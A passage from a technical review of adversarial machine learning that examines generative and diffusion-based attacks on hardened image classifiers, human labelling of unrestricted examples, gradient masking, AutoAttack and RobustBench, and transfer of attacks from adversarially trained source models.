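The same pattern appeared when MalGAN alternated with a malware detector, and the same objection applies because the defender trained only on stored images. A much larger space of possible inputs makes this problem worse. Dunn and colleagues thought the generator was unlikely to "run out" of new attacks because nothing confined it to a small region.

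A second problem is that Dunn and colleagues report no human labels for any of these rounds, so the 80% here is $r$, the share of images that the classifier assigns to an unintended digit. Their earlier human check can't stand in for these labels, because they raised the attack rate from 0.1 to 0.4 for the alternating test. The generator therefore spent four times as many steps on fooling the classifier, which they say makes the images less realistic. If $v$ was still 80%, at least 64% of the generator's output were real adversarial examples. If $v$ had fallen to 40%, that share could be as low as 32%, and nobody knows whether $v$ fell further in later rounds.

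Wrong labels could also have damaged the defence. Nobody labelled the 80,000 new images by hand, so the classifier presumably trained on the intended labels. If one in five showed a different digit, each round added 16,000 mislabelled images. A classifier that has learned to call some 8s a 3 is easy for the next generator to fool.

Dunn and colleagues ran a similar test on the search by Song and colleagues, and adversarial training quickly defeated it. They attribute this to the fixed generator. Once the classifier is correct on every image the generator can produce, searching the generator's inputs finds no errors, whereas fine-tuning can change which images the generator produces.

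That explanation is plausible, but the two tests used different defences. The classifier facing the search trained for 300 steps, each on a batch of 64 new examples made by the attack, which is close to proper adversarial training. The classifier facing the fine-tuned generator trained on a growing store of old images. The search may have lost partly because it faced the better defence. Dunn and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by updating their generator during the classifier's training, much as Wang and Yu did with perturbations on CIFAR-10.

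### Attacks that assume their labels

Several other generators report high success on hardened classifiers without asking anyone to label the images. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, train an ordinary GAN, copy its generator, and then train the copy to fool the classifier. A penalty discourages the copy from straying from the original:

$$\|G_{\text{original}}(z, y) + \rho - G_{\text{attack}}(z, y)\|_2,$$

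where $\rho$ is a small random noise. If the original generator turns a certain noise input into a 3, the copy should turn it into a similar image, and the attack assumes that this is still a 3.

The table gives success rates on four PGD-trained MNIST networks. The middle column shows results for Song and colleagues' attack, which searches a fixed GAN, as run for the *AT-GAN* paper.

| Network | PGD | Search of a fixed GAN | AT-GAN |
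|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| B | 36.2% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| C | 9.6% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| D | 81.1% | 44.5% | 99.7% |

Network D was barely hardened, since PGD still succeeded against it 81.1% of the time. Networks A and C are the useful cases, and against them AT-GAN succeeded roughly ten or more times as often as PGD. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, the networks classified gender. AT-GAN fooled the three PGD-trained networks 97.8% to 99.6% of the time, slightly more often than it fooled their undefended versions.

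Results this high could mean that PGD training offers no protection against such images, or that many of the images no longer show what the attacker intended. Wang and colleagues rely on the distance penalty to rule out the second possibility, but they mark some of their own sample images as unrealistic. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the output stays within a fixed distance of a realistic image. Dunn and colleagues criticised it for this and for stopping the generator from making truly unrestricted examples. They also doubted that all the images still match their labels.

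Adaptive GAN gives a visible example of an attack changing an image's true label. Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, trained a generator that takes an intended class and a target class. When the attack loss applied to every image, 1s and 7s aimed at the target 2 grew spots at the top and bottom that made them look more like 2s. To counter this, Tsai applied the loss only to images that did not yet fool the classifier.

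With no limit on the size of its changes, Adaptive GAN succeeded on 64.2% of its images against the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's group, about six times the rate of the best PGD attack. Against the group's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 61.9%, compared with 52.9% for PGD. Tsai collected no human labels, acknowledged that some images were unconvincing, and called the comparison with PGD somewhat unfair.

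The attack may account for little of the CIFAR-10 result. Tsai started from an ordinary pretrained GAN and reports that two epochs of retraining lowered the classifier's accuracy by 12%. If the GAN had no other retraining, the classifier already misclassified about half of the GAN's images before the attack. Measuring $r$ requires knowing this initial error rate.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) report a far lower rate in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*. They trained ten generators, one per digit, and produced 600,000 images. An MNIST classifier got 8.34% of them wrong. They kept 5,004 images (0.83%) that people could probably read. Dunn and colleagues compared these figures with their own 80% and concluded that their attack was much stronger.

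The 8.34% and the 80% can't be compared, because the first is a value of $r$ and the second is a value of $v$. Sharif and colleagues scored each misclassified image by multiplying the discriminator's estimate of its realism by the probability that the classifier gave to the correct digit, and kept the top 10%. The 0.83% is therefore a tenth of 8.34% however readable the images were, so it doesn't measure how many digits were legible. Their classifier also had no adversarial training, so the experiment shows only that a generator can do badly at this task even against an easy target.

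### Comparing pairs of images

A different test avoids labels almost entirely. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, searched a fixed generator for two noise inputs, $z$ and $z'$, that produce nearly identical images but different answers from the classifier $C$:

$$\max_{z, z'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)), C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le d.$$

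Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the classifier's two answers differ, and $d$ is the largest distance allowed between the images. Neither image has to be near a real one. If the two images look the same but get different answers, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them, whatever the true label is.

They ran the search on a CelebA gender classifier, which gave different labels to 57% of the pairs that were close enough to count. They then trained the classifier to give matching labels, running 500 steps of a new search at every training step. After this training, the classifier still gave different labels to 18% of the old pairs. When they ran the full search again, the retrained classifier gave different labels to 22% of the new pairs.

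The attack therefore recovered only 4 of the 39 percentage points it had lost, or about 10%. The defender did much better than in the 30 rounds of Dunn and colleagues, while keeping the same 97% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Unlike Dunn and colleagues, Jalal and colleagues trained on fresh attacks and did not let the attacker change the generator's weights. Their result shows that adversarial training can work on images far from the training data, at least for images a fixed generator can produce.

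Jalal and colleagues noticed that the two images in a pair sometimes differed in meaningful details, such as facial hair. Someone who sees a beard on only one of two faces might reasonably label them differently, so some of the remaining 22% may be borderline cases. The classifier had in fact become less certain. The average difference between its two sets of probabilities, measured by KL divergence, fell from 2.47 to 0.08.

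On MNIST, they alternated a similar search with ordinary PGD training. Accuracy under PGD with an $L_2$ limit of 1.5 rose from 89.9% to 96.3%, so training on errors found far from the training images seemed to improve robustness near them too. But when they raised the limit to 2.5, accuracy fell by only one point, compared with 14 points for the network trained with PGD alone. Such a small drop can be a sign of gradient masking, and they tested this network only with PGD.

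### Diffusion models

Most recent work on unrestricted attacks uses diffusion models instead of GANs. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The attacker can nudge each step towards an image that the classifier mislabels, without changing the diffusion model's weights.

*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) does this with Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text descriptions. It switches the push off as soon as the classifier gives the target label, and back on if later steps undo the error. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time against the ordinary ResNet-50 it targeted. The same images succeeded 34.7% of the time against an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

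Nobody aimed VENOM at the hardened network, so this was a test of transfer. Even the 34.7% probably overstates the attack's effect. Without any attack, the ordinary ResNet-50 recognised only 72% of Stable Diffusion's images, and that was after Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues had removed the most ambiguous class names. If the hardened network did no better, at least 28% of the images would have counted as errors without the attack.

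A rival method, SD-NAE, had a much higher success rate on the hardened network, 53.4%, but that figure is misleading because Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that nearly half of its images were invalid. They concluded that a fair comparison would require removing the corrupted images by hand, which they did not do.

*AdvAD* (2025) reports an average success rate of 75.3% against adversarially trained models. The attack uses a diffusion-like process but makes only small changes to a real image. The paper excludes unrestricted attacks from its test because their perturbations are too large for a fair comparison, so its results can't show what happens when the limit on the size of the changes is removed.

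*SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people and found that three diffusion attacks and three attacks that alter colours all failed to produce imperceptible changes. This matters to an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but it matters less for the validity of labels, because a picture of a dog can look artificial and still obviously show a dog.

### Hardened classifiers and human judges

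The experiment that comes closest to settling this is by Reznik and colleagues. They searched for inputs to BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, that produced images on which two of four leading adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "garbage truck". The search used no gradients, so gradient masking can't have affected it. They selected 1,008 images and showed each to ten people, who chose between the two classifiers' labels.

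People mostly agreed with each other. A person's answer matched the majority view of the other nine 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers that the search had targeted matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance.

The overall average is 50% by design, because the two targeted classifiers always disagree and each person's choice matches exactly one of them. The averages for individual classifiers could have differed, but each of the four was wrong on about half of its images, even when all ten people agreed on the label. Hardened classifiers therefore make many confident errors on images that people label consistently.

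The errors were partly specific to the targeted classifiers. Another 17 hardened models, not used in the search, agreed with people 61% to 73% of the time. Among these models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy under PGD, which tests robustness within the perturbation limit, and agreement with people outside that limit.

The study is an incomplete test of generative attackers. People had to choose one of two labels and couldn't answer "neither", so some of their agreement may reflect which of two poor labels fit better. The study included no undefended classifiers, so it is unclear whether adversarial training helped. The generator and the classifiers also stayed fixed.

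### A test that would settle the matter

The missing experiment is Dunn and colleagues' alternating test with people labelling the images in every round used to draw conclusions. The labellers should see a random sample of everything the generator produces, because $r \times v$ can't be calculated without including the images that fail to fool the classifier. They should choose from all ten digits or "unclear", without knowing the intended label or the classifier's answer. An image would count as a success if most people agreed on a digit and the classifier gave a different one. By the formal definition, it doesn't matter whether that digit is the one the attacker intended.

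The sample should also include unattacked images from the same GAN, to show how often the classifier gets ordinary generated digits wrong. The same attack should also be run on an undefended classifier. One defended classifier should train on stored images, with any wrong labels corrected, and another on fresh images from a generator that keeps adapting during training. Running the search by Song and colleagues against both would show how much the fixed generator contributed to the search's quick defeat.

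If adversarial training works against attacks beyond the perturbation limit, the confirmed success rate against the second classifier should fall towards the baseline over the rounds. The generator might still fool the classifier often, but increasingly with digits that people can't read or would label the same way the classifier does. If the generator can keep finding new attacks indefinitely, the confirmed rate should stay high and the digits should stay legible.

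This would take a modest number of human judgements. A sample of 1,000 images measures a rate to within about three percentage points, and having five people judge each image takes 5,000 judgements. Checking one classifier at four points over 30 rounds would take 20,000. Song and colleagues needed about 50,000 for each certified classifier in 2018.

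## Whether a low success rate shows a strong classifier or a weak generator

Success rates are easy to measure for attacks within a perturbation limit, because nobody has to label the altered images, but a low rate is hard to interpret. If a generator trained on a hardened classifier fools it on only 11% of images, the classifier may have few errors left, or the generator may have missed most of them. Researchers who test defences therefore treat such a rate as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

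Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) point out in *RobustBench* that computing a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Testers therefore have to work with bounds. Any attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a certificate, which proves that no allowed perturbation works on an image, gives a lower bound.

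### Three rates for one classifier

Suppose a generator fools an adversarially trained classifier on 11% of test images and the best per-image attack fools it on 14%. A certificate proves that no allowed perturbation works on another 80% of the images, so an attack can succeed on at most 20%. These numbers are invented, and any wrong answer counts as a success.

An attacker with this generator can fool the classifier on 11% of images. The other attack succeeds on 14%, so the generator missed vulnerable images that make up at least 3% of the total. The two attacks may also fool different images, so a tester should count an image as vulnerable if either attack succeeds on it. The combined rate could be anywhere from 14% to 20%, the upper limit set by the certificate.

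The certificate also covers attacks not yet invented, so the true share of vulnerable images lies between 14% and 20%. The generator therefore falls 3 to 9 points short of the best possible attack. The gap between 14% and 20% could come from weak attacks or from a loose proof. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often understate robustness considerably, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind.

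Suppose the same kind of generator had fooled the undefended classifier on 95% of images, so its success rate fell by 84 points after hardening. At least 95% of images were vulnerable before hardening and at most 20% afterwards, so hardening accounts for at least 75 of those points. Without the certificate, the tester couldn't prove that any of the drop came from the classifier, because the generator and the per-image attack might be missing the same errors.

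One CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 32.64% accuracy under attack and provably cannot fall below 32.24%, so no generator could lower the measured figure by more than 0.4 points. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Why one generator can miss what a per-image attack finds

A generator has to produce perturbations for every image with one set of weights. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack*, studied when it can match a per-image attack. For classifiers with a smooth loss, they argue that the best perturbation is a piecewise smooth function of the image and its true label. Each piece contains the images from which gradient ascent on the loss leads to the same local maximum. Within a piece, similar images need similar perturbations, but the best perturbation can change abruptly between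 pieces.

A large enough neural network can approximate such a function as closely as desired, so in principle a generator need not be weaker than a per-image attack. But the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. In Haldar and Song's own tests, the learned attack was weaker than PGD on two of three simple datasets.

Let $r$ be an attack's success rate on new images and $r^*$ the rate of the best per-image attack. Let $G_1$ be the best generator that a given architecture allows, $G_2$ the one that does best on the training images, and $G$ the one that training actually produces. The generator's shortfall is then

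$$r^* - r(G) = \underbrace{[r^* - r(G_1)]}_{\text{capacity}} + \underbrace{[r(G_1) - r(G_2)]}_{\text{generalisation}} + \underbrace{[r(G_2) - r(G)]}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Limited capacity explains less of an attack's failure as the generator grows. When Wang and Yu widened their autoencoder from 8 filters to 64, the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network fell by another 25 points, but that of the PGD-hardened network fell by only 1.5. Either the generator's size was not the main obstacle against the hardened network, or 64 filters were still far too few.

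A generator generalises poorly when its perturbations work on its training images but not on new ones. To measure this, a researcher can compare the generator with PGD on both sets. If the generator trails PGD by 1 point on its training images and by 4 on new ones, poor generalisation accounts for about 3 of those 4 points. Comparing only the generator's success rates on the two sets would be misleading, because the classifier may be more robust on images it was trained on.

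When optimisation fails, training runs that start from different random weights often give very different results. Another test is to train the generator to copy PGD's perturbations first, then continue with the usual attack loss. If this raises its success rate, better weights existed and ordinary training failed to find them.

Collapse is a form of optimisation failure in which the generator produces only a few patterns, whatever image it receives. A researcher can detect it by swapping perturbations between images of the same class. If the success rate barely changes, the generator makes little use of the individual image.

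Using few patterns isn't always a weakness. Haldar and Song show that for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the best attack is

$$\lambda(x, y) = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(0.5 - y) \, \operatorname{sign}(\beta),$$

where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $\beta$ holds the classifier's weights. The image $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so one pattern per label is enough. But a generator that receives only the image has to work out the label before it can choose the pattern. This may be why Wang and Yu's label generator, with only ten patterns, did slightly better against the PGD-hardened network than their wide autoencoder.

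No published experiment appears to have measured these causes separately on a hardened classifier.

### Gradient masking

A generator can also fail because of gradient masking, which leaves the classifier's errors in place but makes its gradients useless for finding them. Wiyatno and colleagues distinguish three kinds of masked gradients. Shattered gradients come from operations with no usable derivative, stochastic gradients come from randomness in the classifier, and vanishing gradients shrink towards zero.

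A simple example shows how vanishing gradients would hinder a generator's training. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a score 0.5 higher than the wrong class, which softmax converts to a probability of 62%. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to that lead has a size of 0.38. If a defender multiplies all the scores by 100, the ranking of the classes stays the same for every input, so every adversarial example still works. But the lead is now 50, the wrong class has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and software with ordinary 32-bit precision rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1, which makes the computed gradient zero. Only training images on which the generator already fools the classifier, or nearly does, would still affect the generator's weights.

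AdvGAN's margin loss avoids this problem because it uses the scores before the softmax. Wiyatno and colleagues note that, against an early defence called defensive distillation, attacks on these raw scores tend to do much better than attacks on the probabilities.

A better loss doesn't help when the network's scores change abruptly with small changes to the image. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the scores jump. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence appeared to keep 50.0% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 0.16% when they estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of the image at each of 100 PGD steps.

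That attack runs the network about two million times per image. Training a generator on such gradients with batches of 128 images would take more than 2.5 million runs per update. A generator trained on the raw gradients would probably fail against this network, even though nearly every image has a perturbation that fools it.

Several checks can reveal masking. A tester should suspect it if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one. The tester can also raise the perturbation limit to 0.5, which allows an attack to turn every image grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes should fall to 10%. Tramèr and colleagues studied an ensemble defence based on error-correcting codes that had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that limit. At a limit of 0.031, their attack reduced its accuracy from a reported 57% to 5%.

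The tester should also check whether more computation strengthens the attack. The original evaluation of another ensemble defence used only 10 attack steps, each a tenth of the limit, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, then to 7% with three attempts per image. A different gradient attack then fooled the network on all the remaining images.

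*Auto-ART* (2026), a tool that automates such checks, detected masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

A useful check is to train one generator directly on the hardened classifier and another on an undefended network, then test both on the hardened classifier. If the generator trained on the undefended network does better, the hardened classifier's gradients are probably misleading. Wang and Yu's PGD-hardened networks pass this check, since generators trained directly on one were more effective than generators transferred to a second copy.

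### AdvGAN and the white-box leaderboard

AdvGAN may have beaten PGD on the public MNIST network only because Xiao and colleagues ran a light version of PGD. The MNIST challenge's white-box leaderboard lists stronger attacks, but they target the secret network, whose weights Madry and colleagues released before opening the leaderboard. AdvGAN isn't on that leaderboard.

| Network | Attack | Access to weights | Accuracy left |
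|---|---|---|---|
| Public | PGD, run by Xiao and colleagues | Yes | 93.66% |
| Public | AdvGAN | Yes | 88.93% |
| Secret | AdvGAN | No | 92.76% |
| Secret | PGD, 100 steps, one start | Yes | 92.52% |
| Secret | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | Yes | 89.62% |
| Secret | Square Attack | Not needed | 88.25% |
| Secret | Best entry, August 2021 | Yes | 88.00% |

On the secret network, AdvGAN did almost as well without the weights as single-start PGD did with them. It did slightly better than PGD with the margin loss, which left accuracy at 93.04%. Single-start PGD was too weak a baseline by the rule that white-box attacks should beat black-box ones. Even with 50 restarts, PGD did worse than the Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs. Later gradient-based attacks roughly matched or slightly beat the Square Attack, so the gradients were usable, but plain PGD didn't use them fully.

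AdvGAN beat PGD by 4.7 points on the public network. On the secret network, restarts improved PGD by 2.9 points, and the best attack beat single-start PGD by 4.5 points. If the public network behaves similarly, restarts would remove more than half of AdvGAN's lead, and the best per-image attacks would remove nearly all of it.

The narrow range of the later entries is further evidence that few errors remain. Between May 2018 and August 2021, twelve per-image attacks left accuracy between 88.00% and 88.85%. But the leaderboard ranks each attack separately, so combining them could lower accuracy somewhat further if they fool different digits.

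AdvGAN's low success rate on MNIST therefore mostly reflects a strong classifier. On CIFAR-10, the failure was mostly due to a weak generator, since Wang and Yu's best generator lowered accuracy by 5 points and PGD lowered it by 34.

### Thirteen defences and thirteen adapted attacks

Many developers test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues' main finding was that these tests are typically incomplete. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and reduced their accuracy far below the reported figures, in several cases to almost zero. Most of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

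One defence adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores change too much. Ordinary attacks produce images whose scores change more or less under noise than real images' scores do, so the defence catches them. Tramèr and colleagues picked a real image from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 17%, and to zero when the attack also averaged over the random noise. An attacker could train a generator with the same score-matching loss. AdvGAN's standard loss ignores the rejection step, so a generator trained with that loss might fail for that reason alone.

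None of the thirteen defences was plain PGD training, so these failures don't show that PGD training is weak. In several cases, PGD training accounted for whatever robustness was left. The robustness of a defence that combines adversarial training with averaging predictions over mixtures of images fell from 57% to 43.9%, while adversarial training alone gave 42.5%. Another defence, which randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image, made an adversarially trained network less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used to train it was too weak to find good adversarial examples. A classifier trained against a weak generator could have the same problem.

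They also offer an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but isn't robust. A classifier that defeats AdvGAN may therefore still be easy to fool in other ways.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every classifier is slow and makes results hard to compare. AutoAttack offers a common standard by running four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. None of the four uses a generator. The first two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One uses the ordinary training loss, and the other uses a margin loss that doesn't change when a defender multiplies all the scores by a constant, so the trick in the earlier example wouldn't work against it. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class, and the fourth is the Square Attack.

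RobustBench tests classifiers with AutoAttack and ranks them by their lowest accuracy under AutoAttack or any other reported attack. To keep the test reliable, Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, use random components or run an optimisation procedure for each input. AutoAttack also issues a warning when its result may be unreliable. It did so for a k-Winners-Take-All network, where the Square Attack reduced accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. Running the Square Attack with 30 restarts then lowered accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

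AutoAttack can miss errors in classifiers that meet the rules. One network on the leaderboard, built by adding a new component to an existing hardened network, kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. When testers added adversarial examples made on the original network, its accuracy fell to 64.20%. Tramèr and colleagues found that AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that their own attacks broke completely.

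PGD training has held up much better. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack in 2017, and their leaderboard entry keeps 44.04% under AutoAttack. Four other published defences on the leaderboard keep less than 2%.

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 classifier on the leaderboard, trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, kept 73.71% accuracy with a limit of 8/255. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 75.28% for a modified version of that network, but an adaptive attack reduced this to 73.10%. The leaderboard may be out of date, since *VanillaBench* (2026) found no CIFAR-10 entries for this limit from after 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a network that isn't on the leaderboard.

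On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is 4/255, the highest published robust accuracy appears to be 71.0%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* with a network of about a billion parameters trained on more than a billion images. *MeanSparse* reports 62.12% for the best network it modified.

A generator should aim to cause at least as many errors as AutoAttack, which makes the leading CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard misclassify 26.3% of images, up from 6.3% without any attack. A generator that raised the error rate to 10% would add only 3.7 points, while AutoAttack adds 20.

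### A protocol for telling the two explanations apart

A researcher could test whether a low success rate comes from a strong classifier or a weak generator by running every attack on the same hardened classifier, with the same perturbation limit and test images. The released MNIST network would be an easy place to start because many per-image results already exist for it. A CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench would be more informative because it has many more errors left to find.

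The researcher would first run AutoAttack, PGD with many restarts, and an attack adapted to any unusual part of the classifier, and record which images the classifier gets wrong under each attack. They would also check for gradient masking at this stage, because a generator trained on useless gradients is a poor test of the classifier.

The researcher should next train generators of perhaps four sizes, each with four times as many weights as the last, from five random starting points per size. All 20 should enforce the perturbation limit exactly and train until their success on held-out images stops rising. The researcher should also retune the loss weights for the hardened classifier and try training without a discriminator. As a control, the same generators should come close to PGD's success rate on an undefended version of the classifier. If they don't, their failure on the hardened one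 is uninformative.

If success rises steadily with generator size, the smaller generators lacked capacity. Large differences in success between training runs at the same size would suggest that optimisation failed, as would an improvement after first training the generator to copy PGD. If perturbations work about as well when swapped between images, that would suggest the generator has collapsed to producing similar perturbations for every image. A larger shortfall against PGD on new images than on training images would suggest poor generalisation.

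If the largest generators and the per-image attacks all stop at about the same low success rate and the checks show no masking, the classifier is probably strong. If the per-image attacks still succeed much more often, as PGD did in Wang and Yu's experiment, the generators are weak, regardless of how robust the classifier is. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on a rate near 14% is about ±0.7 percentage points, so the test could easily detect a three-point gap like the one in the invented example.

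## Whether a hardened model teaches a generator attacks that work on other models

A generator trained on a hardened classifier may rarely fool that classifier and still fool others. Hardening the source, the network whose gradients the attacker uses, could therefore lower the attack's success rate on the source but raise it on a separate network, the victim. In an invented example, a generator fools an ordinary source on 95% of images and the victim on 30%. The attacker then hardens the source and retrains the generator, which now fools the source on 20% of images and the victim on 50%. A developer who tested only the source would conclude that the attack had become much weaker and miss its gain against the victim.

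### Per-image attacks from hardened sources

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) ran the largest direct test in *Defense That Attacks*. They collected 36 ImageNet architectures. Some were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and others were vision transformers, which split it into patches and relate the patches to one another. They hardened a copy of each with a perturbation limit of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, using a variant of PGD training that reduces computation by updating both the perturbation and the weights with each gradient calculation.

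Testing every pair would have cost too much, so they used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and a hardened version. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages the source's gradients over 20 brightness levels between a black image and the real one, and carries part of each step's direction into the next. With a limit of 16 and 2,000 images, the victims kept the following average accuracy:

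| Source | Hardened victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Hardened | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Hardening the source model lowered accuracy by a further 35 points on hardened victims and 6 points on ordinary victims. The advantage appeared whether the source and victim were both convolutional networks, both transformers, or one of each.

Awad and colleagues also emphasise that attacks from hardened sources left hardened victims with less accuracy than ordinary victims. That comparison is less informative, because the hardened networks recognised only about 50% to 69% of unaltered images and the attack's limit of 16 was eight times the one used in training. PGD with full access cut the hardened DenseNet-201 to 9.7% accuracy at a limit of 5, so these victims had little protection left at 16. In the *RobustBlack* tests, where the limit was 4, switching to hardened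 sources raised success against hardened victims by only about 6 points on average.

The attack in *Defense That Attacks* computes a new perturbation for every image, so extending its result to generators is an inference. The inference is reasonable because a generator learns from the same gradients. But Wang and Yu's generators barely learned to fool a PGD-hardened network, and a generator that struggles to fool the model it trains against may learn little that works on other models.

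### Shared features and the degree of hardening

Awad and colleagues think that hardened networks rely on features that other networks also use. In their example image of an ostrich, a hardened DenseNet-121 responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responded mainly to feather texture and background. A perturbation that disguises the head should confuse many classifiers, but one that disturbs a particular texture may confuse only the network that depends on it.

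Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this idea more thoroughly. They altered 990 photographs so that the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 source responded to each one much as it did to a chosen target photograph. They then measured how similarly a victim network's last hidden layer responded to the two pictures, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of response. With VGG-16 as the victim, the average similarity was 0.33 for an ordinary source, 0.53 for a lightly hardened one, and 0.33 again for the most heavily hardened one. They suggest that heavily hardened networks don't use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks made on them don't alter those features.

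Targeted attacks on ordinary victim models followed a similar pattern. The table shows success rates with pixel changes of at most 16/255. The hardening limits use the $L_2$ norm. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text descriptions.

| Victim | Ordinary source | Hardened, limit 0.1 | Hardened, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
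| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

More hardening helped against the two transformers but not against the convolutional networks. Against DenseNet-121, the source hardened with a limit of 1 did worse than the unhardened source. Against victims hardened with a limit of 3, success kept rising as the source became more robust. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 for untargeted attacks, which gained only slightly, and only from light hardening.

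Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak as a trade-off. If an attacker moves an image a distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient of the source's loss, the victim's loss rises by approximately

$$\epsilon \, S \, \|\nabla_x \ell_{\text{victim}}\|_2,$$

where $S$ is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients. The attack transfers well when the gradients point in similar directions. It also helps if the source's gradient changes slowly from point to point, because a direction that works near the original image then tends to keep working further away. Zhang and colleagues found that light adversarial training quickly makes the gradient steadier and lowers $S$ only a little. With heavier training, the gradient hardly becomes any steadier, but $S$ continues to fall.

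Attackers may not need adversarial training to get this benefit. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255 to craft attacks on an ordinarily trained source model, and these fooled VGG-16 on 28.7% of images. Using an adversarially trained source raised this to 52.1%. Using a source trained without adversarial examples, but with a penalty on how sharply its outputs respond to changes in the input, raised it to 68.5%.

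These findings may also explain the uneven gains in *Defense That Attacks*. Its training limit let each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image change by 2/255, which allows an $L_2$ norm of up to about 3. Springer and colleagues found that sources hardened to that level shared little more with most ordinary networks than an undefended source did. By that measure, the sources in *Defense That Attacks* were fairly heavily hardened, so they should help a great deal against hardened victims and only a little against ordinary ones.

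### Imitating a hardened source

Li, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Homogeneity*, observed that perturbations made on hardened networks are coarser than those made on ordinary ones, with neighbouring pixels tending to change together. They built a very small network that gives an ordinary network's gradients this structure, and trained it to increase the ordinary network's loss. After training, the small network produced almost the same pattern for every image.

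The pattern raised error rates on nine defended ImageNet classifiers by an average of 21.6 points, about 15.6 points more than a universal perturbation from Poursaeed and colleagues' generator. So a trained attacker can get some of the benefit of a hardened source model without having one. However, some of the nine defences only clean up the input, so the average is weak evidence about PGD training in particular.

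### Adversarial Example Games

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, trained a generator against a classifier that was itself learning to resist it. Their aim was to attack a victim they could neither inspect nor query. They assumed only that it belonged to a known class of classifiers $\mathcal{F}$, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and that they had data similar to its training data. The game is

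$$\max_{g} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(g(x,y,z)), y\big)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(x), y\big)\right].$$

The generator $g$ receives an image $x$, its true label $y$ and a random input $z$, and outputs an altered version of $x$ within the perturbation limit. The classifier $f$ learns to label the altered images correctly, and the $\lambda$ term keeps it accurate on clean images. Unlike a GAN, the game has no discriminator.

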